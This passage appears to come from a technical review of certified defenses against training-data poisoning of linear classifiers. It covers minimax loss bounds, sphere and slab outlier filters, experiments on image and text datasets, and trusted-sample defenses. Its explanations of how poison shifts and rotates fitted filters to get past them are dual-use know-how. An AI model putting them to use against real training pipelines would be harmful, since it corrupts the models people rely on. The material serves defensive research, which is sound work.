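| 3 | 0.70 | 0 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.4 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 3.7 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0 | 5.8 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

U does not fall steadily because the weight overshoots 0.5 and drifts back several times, so the procedure records the lowest value. Stopping after round 4 would have given a valid but slightly loose bound of 0.43. All 11 points are at the edge of the filter, and a learner trained on the clean data plus these points has a loss of 0.4. The upper and lower bounds agree, so M = 0.4.

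### Why the two bounds approach each other

Nobody can work out M by hand on real data, but Proposition 1 of Steinhardt and colleagues limits the gap between the two bounds. The proposition uses regret, a quantity from online learning, where a learner must choose a model in each round before seeing that round's loss function. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight.

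Let θ_t be the model in round t, (x_t, y_t) the worst feasible point for that model, and T = εn the number of rounds. The loss function for round t is

f_t(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t),

and the regret is

Regret(T) = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ).

Let D_p be the set of T points found, and B the lowest training loss that any model achieves on D_c ∪ D_p, again divided by n. Then

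B ≤ M ≤ U\* and U\* − B ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn).

The proof takes a few lines. B comes from one particular attack, so it cannot exceed the maximum M, and M ≤ U\* because every value of U is an upper bound. For the gap, f_t(θ_t) equals U(θ_t), since (x_t, y_t) is the worst point for θ_t. The average of the functions f_t is

(1/n) L(θ; D_c) + (ε/T) Σ ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t).

Because ε/T = 1/n, this is (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p), and its minimum is B. The average regret is therefore the average of the values U(θ_t), minus B. U\* is the lowest of those values, so it cannot exceed their average, which completes the proof.

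In the table, the average of U over the 11 rounds is 0.559 and B is 0.4, so the average regret is about 0.16, although the actual gap is zero. The proposition gives an upper bound on the gap, which can be considerably larger than the gap itself.

Average regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows. For Algorithm 1, Steinhardt and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that

Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2η) + Σ ‖g_t‖²/(2λ_t),

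where g_t and λ_t are the gradient and scale in round t. If no gradient is longer than G, a step size of ρ/(G√T) makes the right-hand side at most ρG√T, so the average regret is at most ρG/√T. Halving this limit takes four times as many rounds. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) gives the same rate for dual averaging, the family to which Algorithm 1 belongs. A learner that does not know T in advance pays an extra factor of √2. When the limit on the weights makes λ grow in proportion to t, the average regret falls faster, like log(T)/T.

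For MNIST-1-7 with ε = 0.3, there are 3,902 rounds. If ρR = 10 and no poisoned point is longer than R, then G is at most 1.3R and the guaranteed gap is 13/√3,902, or about 0.21. At ε = 0.03 there are only 390 rounds, and the guaranteed gap rises to 0.52. Both gaps would be too large to be much use next to a certificate below 0.1. But the defender can compute the actual gap, U\* − B, instead of relying on the worst-case formula, because the procedure produces both U\* and the points needed to compute B. The defender can also run more than εn rounds to lower U\*, since every additional model gives another valid bound.

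The link between regret and duality gaps is much older than its use against poisoning. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses low-regret algorithms to prove the minimax theorem, which von Neumann first proved using topology. *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) proves, for a broad class of two-player games, that the duality gap is at most the sum of the players' regrets divided by T. In Algorithm 1, the attacker's regret is never positive because the attacker responds to each model with the worst possible point, so the gap is at most the learner's regret divided by T.

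### Where convexity matters

Convexity of the loss in θ guarantees that a learner with low regret exists. It also makes U convex, because a maximum of convex functions is convex, so gradient steps approach the lowest value of U. The inequality M ≤ U(θ) holds even if the loss is not convex, and so does the identity in the proof that equates average regret with the gap between B and the average of U.

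F can have any shape, such as a sphere, a list of permitted documents or a set of isolated points, as long as someone can find the worst point in it. The general minimax theorem, as *Approximate Convex Optimization by Online Game Playing* states it, requires both players to choose from convex sets. The attacker meets this requirement, even if F consists of only two points, by choosing what proportion of the poison to place at each point of F, because a mixture of two such choices is another valid choice.

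However, M can be lower than the minimum of U because the number of poisoned points is finite. Suppose F contains only the input x = 1, with either label, and every clean input is zero, so the clean loss is always 1. The learner can fit a single poisoned point perfectly whichever label it has, so M = 1. The minimum of U is 1 + ε, because for any parameters, at least one of the two labels has a loss of at least 1. With two poisoned points, the attacker can use both labels and the learner cannot fit both, so M rises to 1 + ε. The gap between M and the minimum of U shrinks as εn grows, because the attacker can match the ideal proportions more closely with more poisoned points.

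With a non-convex loss, U(θ) still bounds the global minimum of the training loss. But Steinhardt and colleagues warn that an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum with a higher loss, and the certificate would then not apply to the trained model. The lower bound also requires the global minimum, because stopping training early gives a loss that is above B and could exceed M.

### The price of an exact target

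Costa and colleagues show how much harder the problem is without the minimax simplification. They maximize the clean training loss itself, for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This avoids the slack from counting the poisoned points' own loss, which made up the whole bound in the one-dimensional example. Their defender uses no filter, but every feature must lie between 0 and 1, and the poisoned points' labels are fixed in advance.

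They tested eight datasets with at most 57 features and between 64 and about 1,400 training points, adding 5% to 20% poison. They ran a global optimization program 128 times across four versions of the problem, with a one-hour limit per run, and it never proved that it had found the worst attack. With their new formulation, the upper bounds were between 4% and 78% above the loss caused by the best attack found. With the standard formulation, the gap reached 227%, and the program never improved on an upper bound that they had derived by hand from the loss of the all-zero model. That bound plays much the same role as U(0).

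Steinhardt and colleagues target a quantity that may overstate the harm, which lets them minimize a convex function and measure how far from M the result is. Costa and colleagues target a quantity closer to what the defender cares about, but they have not been able to compute it exactly, even on small datasets.

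## What the bounds show on image and text datasets

Steinhardt and colleagues computed their bounds for support vector machines on four two-class tasks, two with images and two with text.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean training points | Features | Test error without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
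| Enron | Spam and ordinary email | 4,137 | 5,166 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | Positive and negative reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |

The error rates are from Koh and colleagues, who used the same datasets. For Dogfish, a neural network called Inception-v3 first turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, which the linear classifier uses as features instead of pixels.

The defender applies the oracle sphere and slab filters together. In the published plots of the attacks, each threshold is at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter alone deletes about 30% of the clean points. Such strict filters tightly limit where the attacker can place poisoned points, but they also make step (iii) of the derivation less reliable, because the bound assumes that the defender still trains on the deleted clean points.

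### The image datasets

At ε = 0.3, the attacker adds 3,902 images to MNIST-1-7 and 540 to Dogfish. The computed upper bound U\* stays below 0.1 on both datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues certify error rates of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, subject to the approximations in steps (i) and (iii).

The duality gap on these datasets is almost zero, far below the upper limit given by the regret formula, so no other set of feasible points could cause a noticeably higher training loss than the algorithm's attack.

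The highest test error that any of their attacks caused was 4%, for ε up to 0.3. They tried the attack from their own algorithm and two simpler ones from earlier work. One of the simpler attacks adjusts the poisoned points by gradient steps to raise the test loss, and the other inserts copies of clean points with the opposite label if the copies pass the filter. Both did less damage than the algorithm's attack, and the gradient method seemed to get stuck in local minima. The difference between 4% and the certified 7% and 10% is partly due to the hinge loss, which also counts points that the model classifies correctly with a margin below 1.

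The attacker could place poison anywhere in the feasible set, but most of it ended up near a single point on the edge. Koh and colleagues later proved that concentrating the poison in this way does not weaken the attack if the filter is fixed and the feasible inputs for each label form a convex set, as they do for the sphere and slab. Under these conditions, an attacker who can induce a given support vector machine with many different points can also induce it with two distinct points, one per class, using no more poison in total. The theorem allows fractional copies of a point, so, as Costa and colleagues note, it does not justify using only two locations when the number of poisoned points in each class is a fixed whole number.

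### The text datasets

On IMDB, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The attacker added 750 reviews, and the model made about 2,750 more mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews. The filter already used the true class means, so better estimates of them could not have helped. A single successful attack is enough for a defender to reject this filter, even without an upper bound. An upper bound can show how much more damage other attacks could do, but on both text datasets it is far above the loss that the attacks caused.

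The gap between the upper bound and the attack comes from the requirement that word counts be whole numbers. The bound may be loose because it allows fractional counts, and the attack may be weak because effective documents with whole-number counts are hard to find. For Enron, Steinhardt and colleagues used an integer programming solver to search for an approximately optimal document. IMDB was too large for the solver, so they randomly rounded each count in the fractional solution up or down.

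Random rounding pushes a document away from its class mean. A count of 0.3 contributes 0.09 to the squared length of x. Rounding turns it into 1 with probability 0.3 and into 0 otherwise, which raises its average contribution to 0.3. In the earlier example, the sphere has radius 10 and surrounds a class mean close to zero. With IMDB's vocabulary and equal weights on all words, the worst fractional document contains about 0.033 of every word and lies exactly on the sphere. After rounding, it contains about 2,992 words and is about 55 from the center, so the filter deletes it.

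Steinhardt and colleagues dealt with this by using a smaller radius when they searched for the fractional point. Koh and colleagues observed that this restricts the attacker more than necessary and generally weakens the attack, so they limited the expected squared distance after rounding instead. With 3% poison, their attacks reached 24% error on Enron and 29% on IMDB. They tested these attacks against fitted filters that dropped 5% of each class, so the error rates are not lower bounds for the stricter oracle filter. Still, the results make it plausible that part of the original gap came from a weak attack rather than a loose upper bound.

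The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues could in principle settle how much each source contributes, but IMDB is far too large for it.

### How irrelevant features help the attacker

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's vulnerability to its high dimension and many irrelevant words. These words enlarge the feasible set without moving the class means further apart. The formula for the worst point under both filters shows how this affects U.

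Suppose the classes differ only in the first feature, with means at 2 and −2, and every feature has variance 1, so the sphere needs a radius of about √d. The slab allows a displacement of 1 along the first feature. The model has a weight of 0.5 on that feature, and its weights on all the others together have length 0.1. The loss at the worst feasible point is then

1 − 0.5 · (2 − 1) + 0.1 · √(d − 1).

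This is about 1.5 with 100 features and about 10.5 with 10,000. At ε = 0.03, the poisoned term in U rises from 0.045 to 0.315, even though the model and the separation between the classes do not change.

In this example the learner can solve the problem by setting the other weights to zero. A review classifier can't do this as easily, because the evidence of a review's sentiment is spread over thousands of words. Lowering the weights on rare words reduces the attacker's influence but makes the model worse on clean reviews. Minimizing U finds the best balance between these effects, but with many features the minimum can still be high.

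### A bound based on the clean model

Suya and colleagues asked why some datasets withstand poisoning even when the learner has no filter. Their Theorem 5.7 gives an upper bound on the error that any attack can cause. Let h_c be the linear model with the lowest expected loss L(h_c) on the clean distribution, and let w_c be its weights. The poisoned points must lie in a set C, which reflects the data format and any filter in use. The projected constraint size is the width of C along the weights:

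Size = max over C of ⟨w_c, x⟩ − min over C of ⟨w_c, x⟩.

The theorem states that the poisoned model's error rate is at most

L(h_c) + ε · ℓ(Size),

where ℓ(t) is the loss on a point that the model gets wrong by a score of t. For the hinge loss, ℓ(t) = 1 + t.

The proof mostly follows the argument for M ≤ U(θ₀), with the clean model as θ₀. The new step is that the clean model's score on any point in C has an absolute value of at most Size. This requires the clean model's decision boundary to pass through C. Suya and colleagues mention this condition only in the proof and say that it typically holds in practice.

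The result is essentially U evaluated at the clean model, but the theorem replaces the highest loss in the feasible set with an overestimate based on the set's full width. In the one-dimensional example with clean points at 2 and −2, a filter radius of 8 and ε = 0.1, the model θ = 0.5 has no clean loss, and U(0.5) = 0.4. The permitted inputs run from −10 to 10, so Size is 10 and the theorem gives 0.1 · 11 = 1.1. Error cannot exceed 1, so the simpler formula is useless as a limit on error here, though it identifies the quantities that matter.

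Suya and colleagues also looked for the model that gives the lowest upper bound, by minimizing a version of U that penalizes large weights. With 3% poison and no filter, their upper bounds on the error were 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached only 3.6% and 8.7%. They suspect that much of the gap comes from using the hinge loss in place of the error rate. The oracle filters gave far lower upper bounds, 7% and 10%, even with ten times as much poison.

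### The exact worst case in one dimension

Suya and colleagues found the exact worst case, instead of a bound, for the two Gaussian classes on a line mentioned earlier. The classes are equally common, with means γ₁ and γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. Poisoned inputs can lie anywhere between −u and u, and the classifier's weight is limited to +1 or −1.

An optimal attack needs only two locations, the extreme points u with the label −1 and −u with the label +1. As long as the weight keeps its sign, distance brings the attacker no extra pull on the boundary, because the slope of the hinge loss is the same for every point with a margin below 1. The total pull is therefore at most ε, and the boundary stops where the clean data pull back equally hard. If the boundary moves by s, the error rate becomes

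½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s)/(2σ)) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s)/(2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With means at −2 and 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.03, the boundary moves by 0.12, and the error rises only from 2.28% to 2.36%. At ε = 0.3, the boundary moves by 1.28, and the error reaches 11.9%.

The poison's distance matters if it can make the learner reverse the sign of the weight. With the correct sign and the boundary at zero, the poison adds ε(1 + u) to the loss. Reversing the sign removes this loss but raises the average clean loss from 0.08 to 3.00. The learner switches once ε(1 + u) exceeds 2.92, and its error is then 97.7%. This requires u to be about 96 at ε = 0.03 and about 8.7 at ε = 0.3. If the means are at −1 and 1, a u of about 53 is enough at ε = 0.03. The failure is easier to cause when the classes are close together and when the range of permitted inputs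 is wide.

The switch is sudden partly because only two weights were allowed. In simulations where the weight could take any value, the error grew gradually with u. Extreme poisoned points made the learner shrink its weight, which brought the scores of the two classes closer together. A small shift of the boundary then misclassified more points.

### Measuring separation and width on real datasets

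To compare real datasets, Suya and colleagues define two more quantities along the clean model's weights. The projected separability, Sep, is the distance between the two classes' average scores. The projected standard deviation, SD, measures how much the scores vary within a class, and is the square root of the average of the two class variances, weighted by how common each class is. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes Sep, SD and Size but not the predictions, so Suya and colleagues compare the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Both ratios should be higher for datasets that are harder to poison.

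They ran four strong attacks, at 3% poison, on support vector machines that had no filter, and recorded the most successful attack for each dataset. The table gives errors as percentages and added errors in percentage points.

| Dataset | Clean error | Added error | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST-6-9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
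| MNIST-4-9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On MNIST-1-7, the distance between the average scores is 23% of the width available to the attacker, a ratio called Sep/Size. On Enron the ratio is 1%, and the same share of poison adds 13 times as much error as on MNIST-1-7. IMDB has the lowest ratio, 0.2%, but the attacks were too slow to run on it.

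A dataset can have a low clean error and still be vulnerable to poisoning. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of points closest to the clean model's decision boundary. Removing them lowers the clean error to 0.2%, but poison does as much damage as before. Adult, a set of census records, has by far the highest clean error, yet it is one of the hardest datasets to poison.

The upper bound in Theorem 5.7 holds for every attack, and the one-dimensional result is exact, but the table shows only a correlation, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge. Three of its seven rows are digit pairs from the same collection, and two are versions of Enron. The ratios also depend on which test points are included, and the table uses only those that the clean model classifies correctly. With all test points included, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, not far above Enron's 1.15, although Adult is much harder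 to poison. The added errors come from known attacks, so they are lower bounds on the true vulnerability. On Enron, some of the attacks became less effective as the poisoned fraction increased, which would never happen with an optimal attack.

Suya and colleagues also changed the data directly in two further experiments. In the first, they let poisoned pixels in MNIST-1-7 exceed the normal maximum of 1. Raising the maximum to 10 increased the added error from 2.4 to 15.6 points. The clean data and Sep/SD stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the width of the feasible set matters in itself. In the second, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it. The added error rose to as much as 8.1 points as Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55. But Sep/Size also fell by about half, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

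Better features may also help. When a linear classifier used features from a neural network to tell photographs of trucks from photographs of ships, poisoning did less damage if the network was deeper or had trained for longer. The added error had a correlation of −0.98 with both Sep/SD and Sep/Size. When the network's own training data contained no trucks or ships, the correlations were weaker, at −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

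### What filtering changes

If the width of the feasible set matters, a filter should help by reducing it. Suya and colleagues tested this on Enron with combined sphere and slab filters. At 3% poison, the filters lowered the error from 34.8% to 28.8%. They raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD at 1.18. They also removed some useful clean data, since the error without poison rose from 2.9% to 3.2%.

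The improvement is small for such a large change in width. With the filters, Enron has a higher Sep/Size than Dogfish has without any, but the attack still adds 25.6 points of error on Enron, compared with 7.9 on Dogfish. A likely reason is that the scores of Enron's two classes overlap so much that even a small shift of the boundary affects many emails, and restricting the attacker's points does not reduce that overlap.

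On MNIST-1-7, where the classes are far apart, filtering was much more effective. With 10% poison, it cut the added error from 7.7 points to 1.0. When there was no poison, however, the filters doubled the error from 1.2% to 2.4%.

Dogfish falls between these two cases. Without a filter, 3% poison added about 8 points of error in Suya and colleagues' experiment. With the oracle filters, none of Steinhardt and colleagues' attacks raised the error above 4%, even at 30% poison. The comparison is rough because Suya and colleagues also used newer attacks that could see the test images, a different limit on the weights and a fixed range for each feature. But filtering also reduced the damage in their own setup, where adding sphere and slab filters cut it by about half at 3% poison.

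The unfiltered attacks on Dogfish also reveal a problem with step (i), the assumption that training loss is close to test loss. At 3% poison, the strongest attacks raised the error on the test images to 31.8%, while the error on the clean training images was only 6.5%. Suya and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the test images. They think 31.8% overestimates the error on new photographs, so their figure of about 8 points takes both the training and the test images into account. The certified 10% limits the loss on the training images, so it may give little protection against an attacker who knows the test photographs in advance.

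## Filters fitted to the poisoned data

The certified error rates of 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish hold only for an oracle filter. When the filter is fitted to the poisoned data, the poisoned points distort the model and also move the centers from which the filter measures distance.

In the one-dimensional example with clean points at 2 and −2 and a filter of radius r, suppose the attacker puts all εn poisoned points in the positive class, at a distance a from its true mean, toward the other class. The class now has n/2 clean points and εn poisoned ones, so its estimated mean moves by

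a · εn/(n/2 + εn) = a · 2ε/(1 + 2ε).

This leaves the poison at distance a/(1 + 2ε) from the estimated mean, so it passes the filter as long as a ≤ r(1 + 2ε). The effective radius grows by a factor of 1 + 2ε. If the attacker split the poison equally between the classes, each radius would grow by a factor of only 1 + ε.

Fitting the filter to the poisoned data raises the bound from εr/2 to εr(1 + 2ε)/2. At ε = 0.3 and r = 3, the bound rises from 0.45 to 0.72. The fixed filter stopped the poison at x = −1, but the fitted filter lets it reach x = −2.8, beyond the mean of the opposite class. At ε = 0.03, the bound rises only from 0.045 to 0.048.

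This calculation keeps the radius at r and estimates only the mean, as Steinhardt and colleagues do. A defender who instead sets the radius to drop the farthest 5% of each class in the combined clean and poisoned data has no worst-case guarantee at ε = 0.3. With 1,000 clean points, the positive class contains 500 clean and 300 poisoned points, and the filter drops 40 of these 800. At least 260 poisoned points survive, however far away they are.

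### How the slab rotates

With two or more features, the poison can also rotate the slab, because moving an estimated class mean sideways changes the direction of the line between the means.

In the earlier example, the class means are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the sphere has radius 3, and the slab allows a displacement of 1. At ε = 0.3, poison that moves the positive mean straight toward the other class can be displaced by 1.96. Poison that is also displaced along the second feature tilts the line between the means by about 23 degrees, and the tilted slab allows a displacement of 3.76 along the original line. For the model θ = (0.5, 0), the loss at the poisoned point is 0.5 under the oracle filter, 0.98 if the poison only moves the mean straight toward the other class, and 1.88 if it also tilts the slab.

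In general, if all the poison is at one location on the edge of the widened sphere, the slab admits a displacement along the original line of up to

(1 + 2ε)(s_y + 2εr_y²)/D,

where D is the true distance between the class means, as long as this is less than the widened radius. The term with r_y² comes from the rotation. It grows with the number of features, because the sphere's radius grows like √d. With 100 features, a radius of 10 and ε = 0.03, the slab in the example admits a displacement of 2.65. If the mean could only slide, the limit would be 1.08. The slab therefore loses much of its value in high dimensions even when the poisoned fraction is small.

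### An upper bound for a filter that moves

Against a fixed filter, the attacker's best response to an announced model is to repeat a single point εn times. This no longer holds for a fitted filter, because some points may be worth adding only for their effect on the means, so the attacker has to choose all the points together.

Steinhardt and colleagues make this problem manageable by replacing the εn points with a probability distribution π over labeled points. A real attack gives each of its points a weight of 1/(εn), while the relaxed problem allows any weights. Every location with positive weight must pass F(π), the filter that π itself produces. The function to minimize becomes

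Ũ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over π of E_π[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where E_π is the average over π. The relaxation only gives the attacker more options, so M ≤ Ũ(θ) still holds for every θ.

The worst distribution of poisoned points needs at most four locations, two in each class. If two poisoned points in the same class both have positive hinge loss, moving them to their weighted average leaves the class mean, and therefore the filter, unchanged. The merged point passes the filter because, once the means are fixed, the feasible inputs for each label form a convex set. The expected loss also stays the same, because the hinge loss is linear in x wherever it is positive. Two points with zero loss can be merged in the same way. Each class therefore needs at most one location with positive loss and one with zero loss. The zero-loss location helps the attacker only by shifting the class mean.

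For given weights, the estimated mean of class y is

μ̂_y = (p_y μ_y + επ_a x_a + επ_b x_b)/(p_y + επ_a + επ_b),

where p_y is the number of clean points in the class divided by n, and x_a and x_b are the poisoned locations in that class, with weights π_a and π_b. Putting this into the slab condition multiplies unknown points by one another, so the problem is not convex in their coordinates.

The loss and the filter conditions depend only on the inner products among seven vectors: the four poisoned locations, the two clean class means and θ. Steinhardt and colleagues treat the 7 × 7 matrix of these inner products as the unknown. The loss and all the conditions are linear in its entries. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, as every matrix of inner products is. Maximizing the loss under these conditions is a semidefinite program, a type of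 convex problem that standard software can solve.

The matrix is symmetric, so it has 28 distinct entries. The clean means and the model determine six of them, leaving 22 unknowns whether the data have 784 features or 2,048. If there are at least seven features, every solution corresponds to actual points, and the defender can recover those points from the matrix.

The program needs the four weights in advance. They add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. Steinhardt and colleagues draw the weights at random many times, solve the program for each draw and keep the highest loss.

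### The two lost guarantees

For a fixed filter, Proposition 1 limits the gap between the upper bound and the loss the attack causes. Its proof combines the worst points from every round into one attack. This attack is feasible because a fixed filter passes each point regardless of the others, whereas whether a point passes a fitted filter depends on the rest of the poison.

In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.3 and r = 3, the attacker can put all the poison at −2.8 with the label +1, or all of it at 2.8 with the label −1. Either attack moves the mean of the poisoned class by 1.8, which is enough for the poison to pass the filter. If half the poison goes to each location, each class mean moves by only 1.1. The poisoned points are then 3.7 from their estimated means, and the filter deletes them. This mixture of two feasible distributions is infeasible, so the set of feasible distributions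 is not convex and Proposition 1 no longer applies.

This gap may persist however many poisoned points there are. In an earlier example, every clean input was zero and the attacker could use only x = 1, with either label. If a fitted filter accepted poison with either label but never with both at once, the learner could fit whatever poison it received, so M would be 1. But a learner that had to choose its model before the attacker chose the poison could never guarantee a loss below 1 + ε.

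Steinhardt and colleagues still get a lower bound by sampling εn points from each round's distribution and keeping the most damaging set. They report that this often gives good attacks and upper bounds in practice, but no theorem limits the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

The upper bound is no longer certain either. Ũ(θ) is a valid upper bound only if the computation finds the maximum over all weights, and random draws can miss it, which makes the computed bound too low. In the one-dimensional example, the worst case puts all the weight on one location. If the draws are uniform, only about one in 1,000 gives a particular location more than 90% of the weight. A search whose best draw put 90% of the poison in one class and 10% in the other would give a bound of 0.67 instead of 0.72. A fine grid of weights would solve this if someone could prove how much the maximum can change between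 neighboring grid points, but Steinhardt and colleagues give no such proof.

### Results on the image datasets

Steinhardt and colleagues tested sphere and slab filters fitted to the mixture on both image datasets. At ε = 0.3, their attack raised the test error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%, and the average test hinge loss from 0.03 to 0.69. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22% and the hinge loss from 0.05 to 0.59. With the oracle filter, none of their attacks at this budget had raised the error above 4%.

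These results come from actual attacks, so they hold even without the lost guarantees. They are consistent with the oracle certificates, but they show that an oracle certificate can be a poor guide to the same filter when it is fitted to poisoned data. On MNIST-1-7, almost all the poison was at a single location. This poison rotated the slab so far that the filter accepted points well beyond the mean of the opposite class, and the sphere was too wide to exclude them.

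Smaller attacks did much less damage. For ε up to 0.05, Steinhardt and colleagues put the maximum training loss on MNIST-1-7 at 0.12, and they consider both image datasets resilient at this level. That loss still allows up to 12% error on the clean training images, and the 0.12 figure is reliable only if the random draws came close to the worst weights. Koh and colleagues later found that a broad range of common fitted filters still allow large increases in test error even at 3% poison.

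### What a small trusted sample restores

Suppose the defender estimates each class mean only from k points known to be clean. The poison can then no longer move the filter, so the feasible set is fixed. Finding the worst point is again a simple quadratic program, and Proposition 1 applies. The only remaining error in the means is sampling error.

For data with variance 1 along each axis, the average of k trusted points is typically about √(d/k) from the true mean. Every point that passes a sphere filter of radius r centered on that average is then within r + √(d/k) of the true mean. If r is about √d, the effective radius grows by a factor of 1 + 1/√k, regardless of the number of features. For a filter fitted to the mixture, the factor can reach 1 + 2ε. Getting below 1 + 2ε takes three trusted points per class at ε = 0.3 and about 280 at ε = 0.03.

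The slab needs a larger sample because its direction depends on the difference between two estimated means. With 784 features and 100 trusted points per class, the error in this difference has a length of about 4. If the true means are also 4 apart, the slab points about 45 degrees away from the right direction. It therefore filters worse than the oracle slab, but the attacker cannot turn it any further. The defender can compute U for this exact filter at the design stage and decide whether it is low enough.

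The mixture may add little to a good trusted estimate of the mean. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study samples that each have their own known probability of corruption, which is zero for trusted points. For distributions confined to a ball of radius R, they prove that the lowest achievable squared error is, up to a constant factor, R² times the minimum over t of

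1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of samples with a corruption probability of at most t. With k trusted points and a very large untrusted pool with corruption probability λ, the defender can achieve about 1/k by using only the trusted points, or about λ² by using everything. Once k exceeds 1/λ², the pool improves the estimate by at most a constant factor. Ignoring constants, this happens at about 19 trusted points for ε = 0.3 and about 1,200 for ε = 0.03. The classifier can still benefit from the pool, so a sensible defender would use the trusted points to position the filter and the filtered pool to train the model.

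The learner needs trusted points if poison can outnumber the clean data. With two equal classes, this can happen within one class once ε exceeds 0.5. The attacker can then imitate a clean class with a different mean, and the learner can't tell from the mixture which group is real. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) proposed a "semi-verified" model for such cases, in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a few verified points. The learner first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of m candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. It then needs only about log m verified points to choose among them.

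Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, made this approach much more accurate for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction. If a fraction α of the pool is clean, log²(1/α)/t⁴ trusted points, up to a constant factor, are enough to locate the mean to within t. This number does not depend on the dimension d, whereas averaging the trusted points alone takes about d/t² of them. But the method needs an enormous pool of untrusted points. For α = 1/4 and t = 0.5, with the unspecified constants set to 1, the number required has more than 900 digits. The best possible rates for combining trusted and untrusted data are still unknown.

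A defender can also check a random part of the pool after collecting it. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) combines an automated score, which estimates whether each point is clean, with an audit that establishes the truth for a small random subset. It scales up the errors found in the audit to the size of the pool and uses them to correct sums computed from the scores. On average over the random choice of subset, the corrected sums equal the sums over the clean points alone, however bad the scores are. The same correction would work for the sums behind a class mean. However, a certificate has to hold for the audit that the defender actually carried out. If that audit covers 1% of the pool, each error it finds counts 100 times, so the corrected sums can be far from their average.

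Clean reference data also help the defender choose a threshold. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe a standard method that compares a new point's outlier score with those of n clean reference points. The filter rejects the point if

(1 + the number of reference points with an equal or higher score)/(n + 1)

is at most a chosen level, such as 0.05. The probability that the filter rejects a clean point is then no higher than that level, whatever the distribution of the data. This limits the number of clean points that the filter deletes, which matters for step (iii) of the derivation, but not how much loss the model has on them. It also does not limit the harm from poison that passes. Bashari and colleagues prove that the rejection rate stays below the chosen level even with some outliers in the reference set,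 provided that these tend to have high scores. They exclude adversarial outliers, and an attacker could deliberately choose points with low scores.

### Obtaining clean examples

Early experiments with trusted data gave encouraging results against weak attacks. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) fitted a separate outlier detector to trusted examples from each class. Without a filter, 20% poison raised the error on a spam dataset from 11.2% to 19.5%. With a filter based on the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted email, the error stayed at 11.4% for every amount of poison they tried.

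The attacks in this experiment were not designed to evade the filter, so the results don't indicate the worst case. The detector also used 200 trusted emails, as many as there were clean emails in the classifier's training set. A defender with that much trusted data could train on it alone. Paudice and colleagues warn that an attacker who can poison the trusted set can also corrupt the detector.

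Later defenses, many of them designed for targeted attacks and backdoors, often need more trusted data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that assume 100, 1,000 or 10,000 verified images. It also cites experiments by Zeng and colleagues in which five such defenses failed when less than 1% of the verified set was poisoned. A single bad image among 100 made one of them perform worse than random selection.

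Human inspection may not keep a verified set that clean. In the same experiments, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and slightly altered pixels. Han and colleagues instead use a small set that includes both confirmed poison and clean examples. On CIFAR-10, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of targeted attacks without triggers, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. These results are for known attacks and do not bound what other attacks could do.

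In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) start from a source that was clean at some point and give a polynomial-time test for whether someone has since poisoned it. They prove only that the test does better than guessing, and their theorem does not limit the loss of a model trained on data that pass the test.

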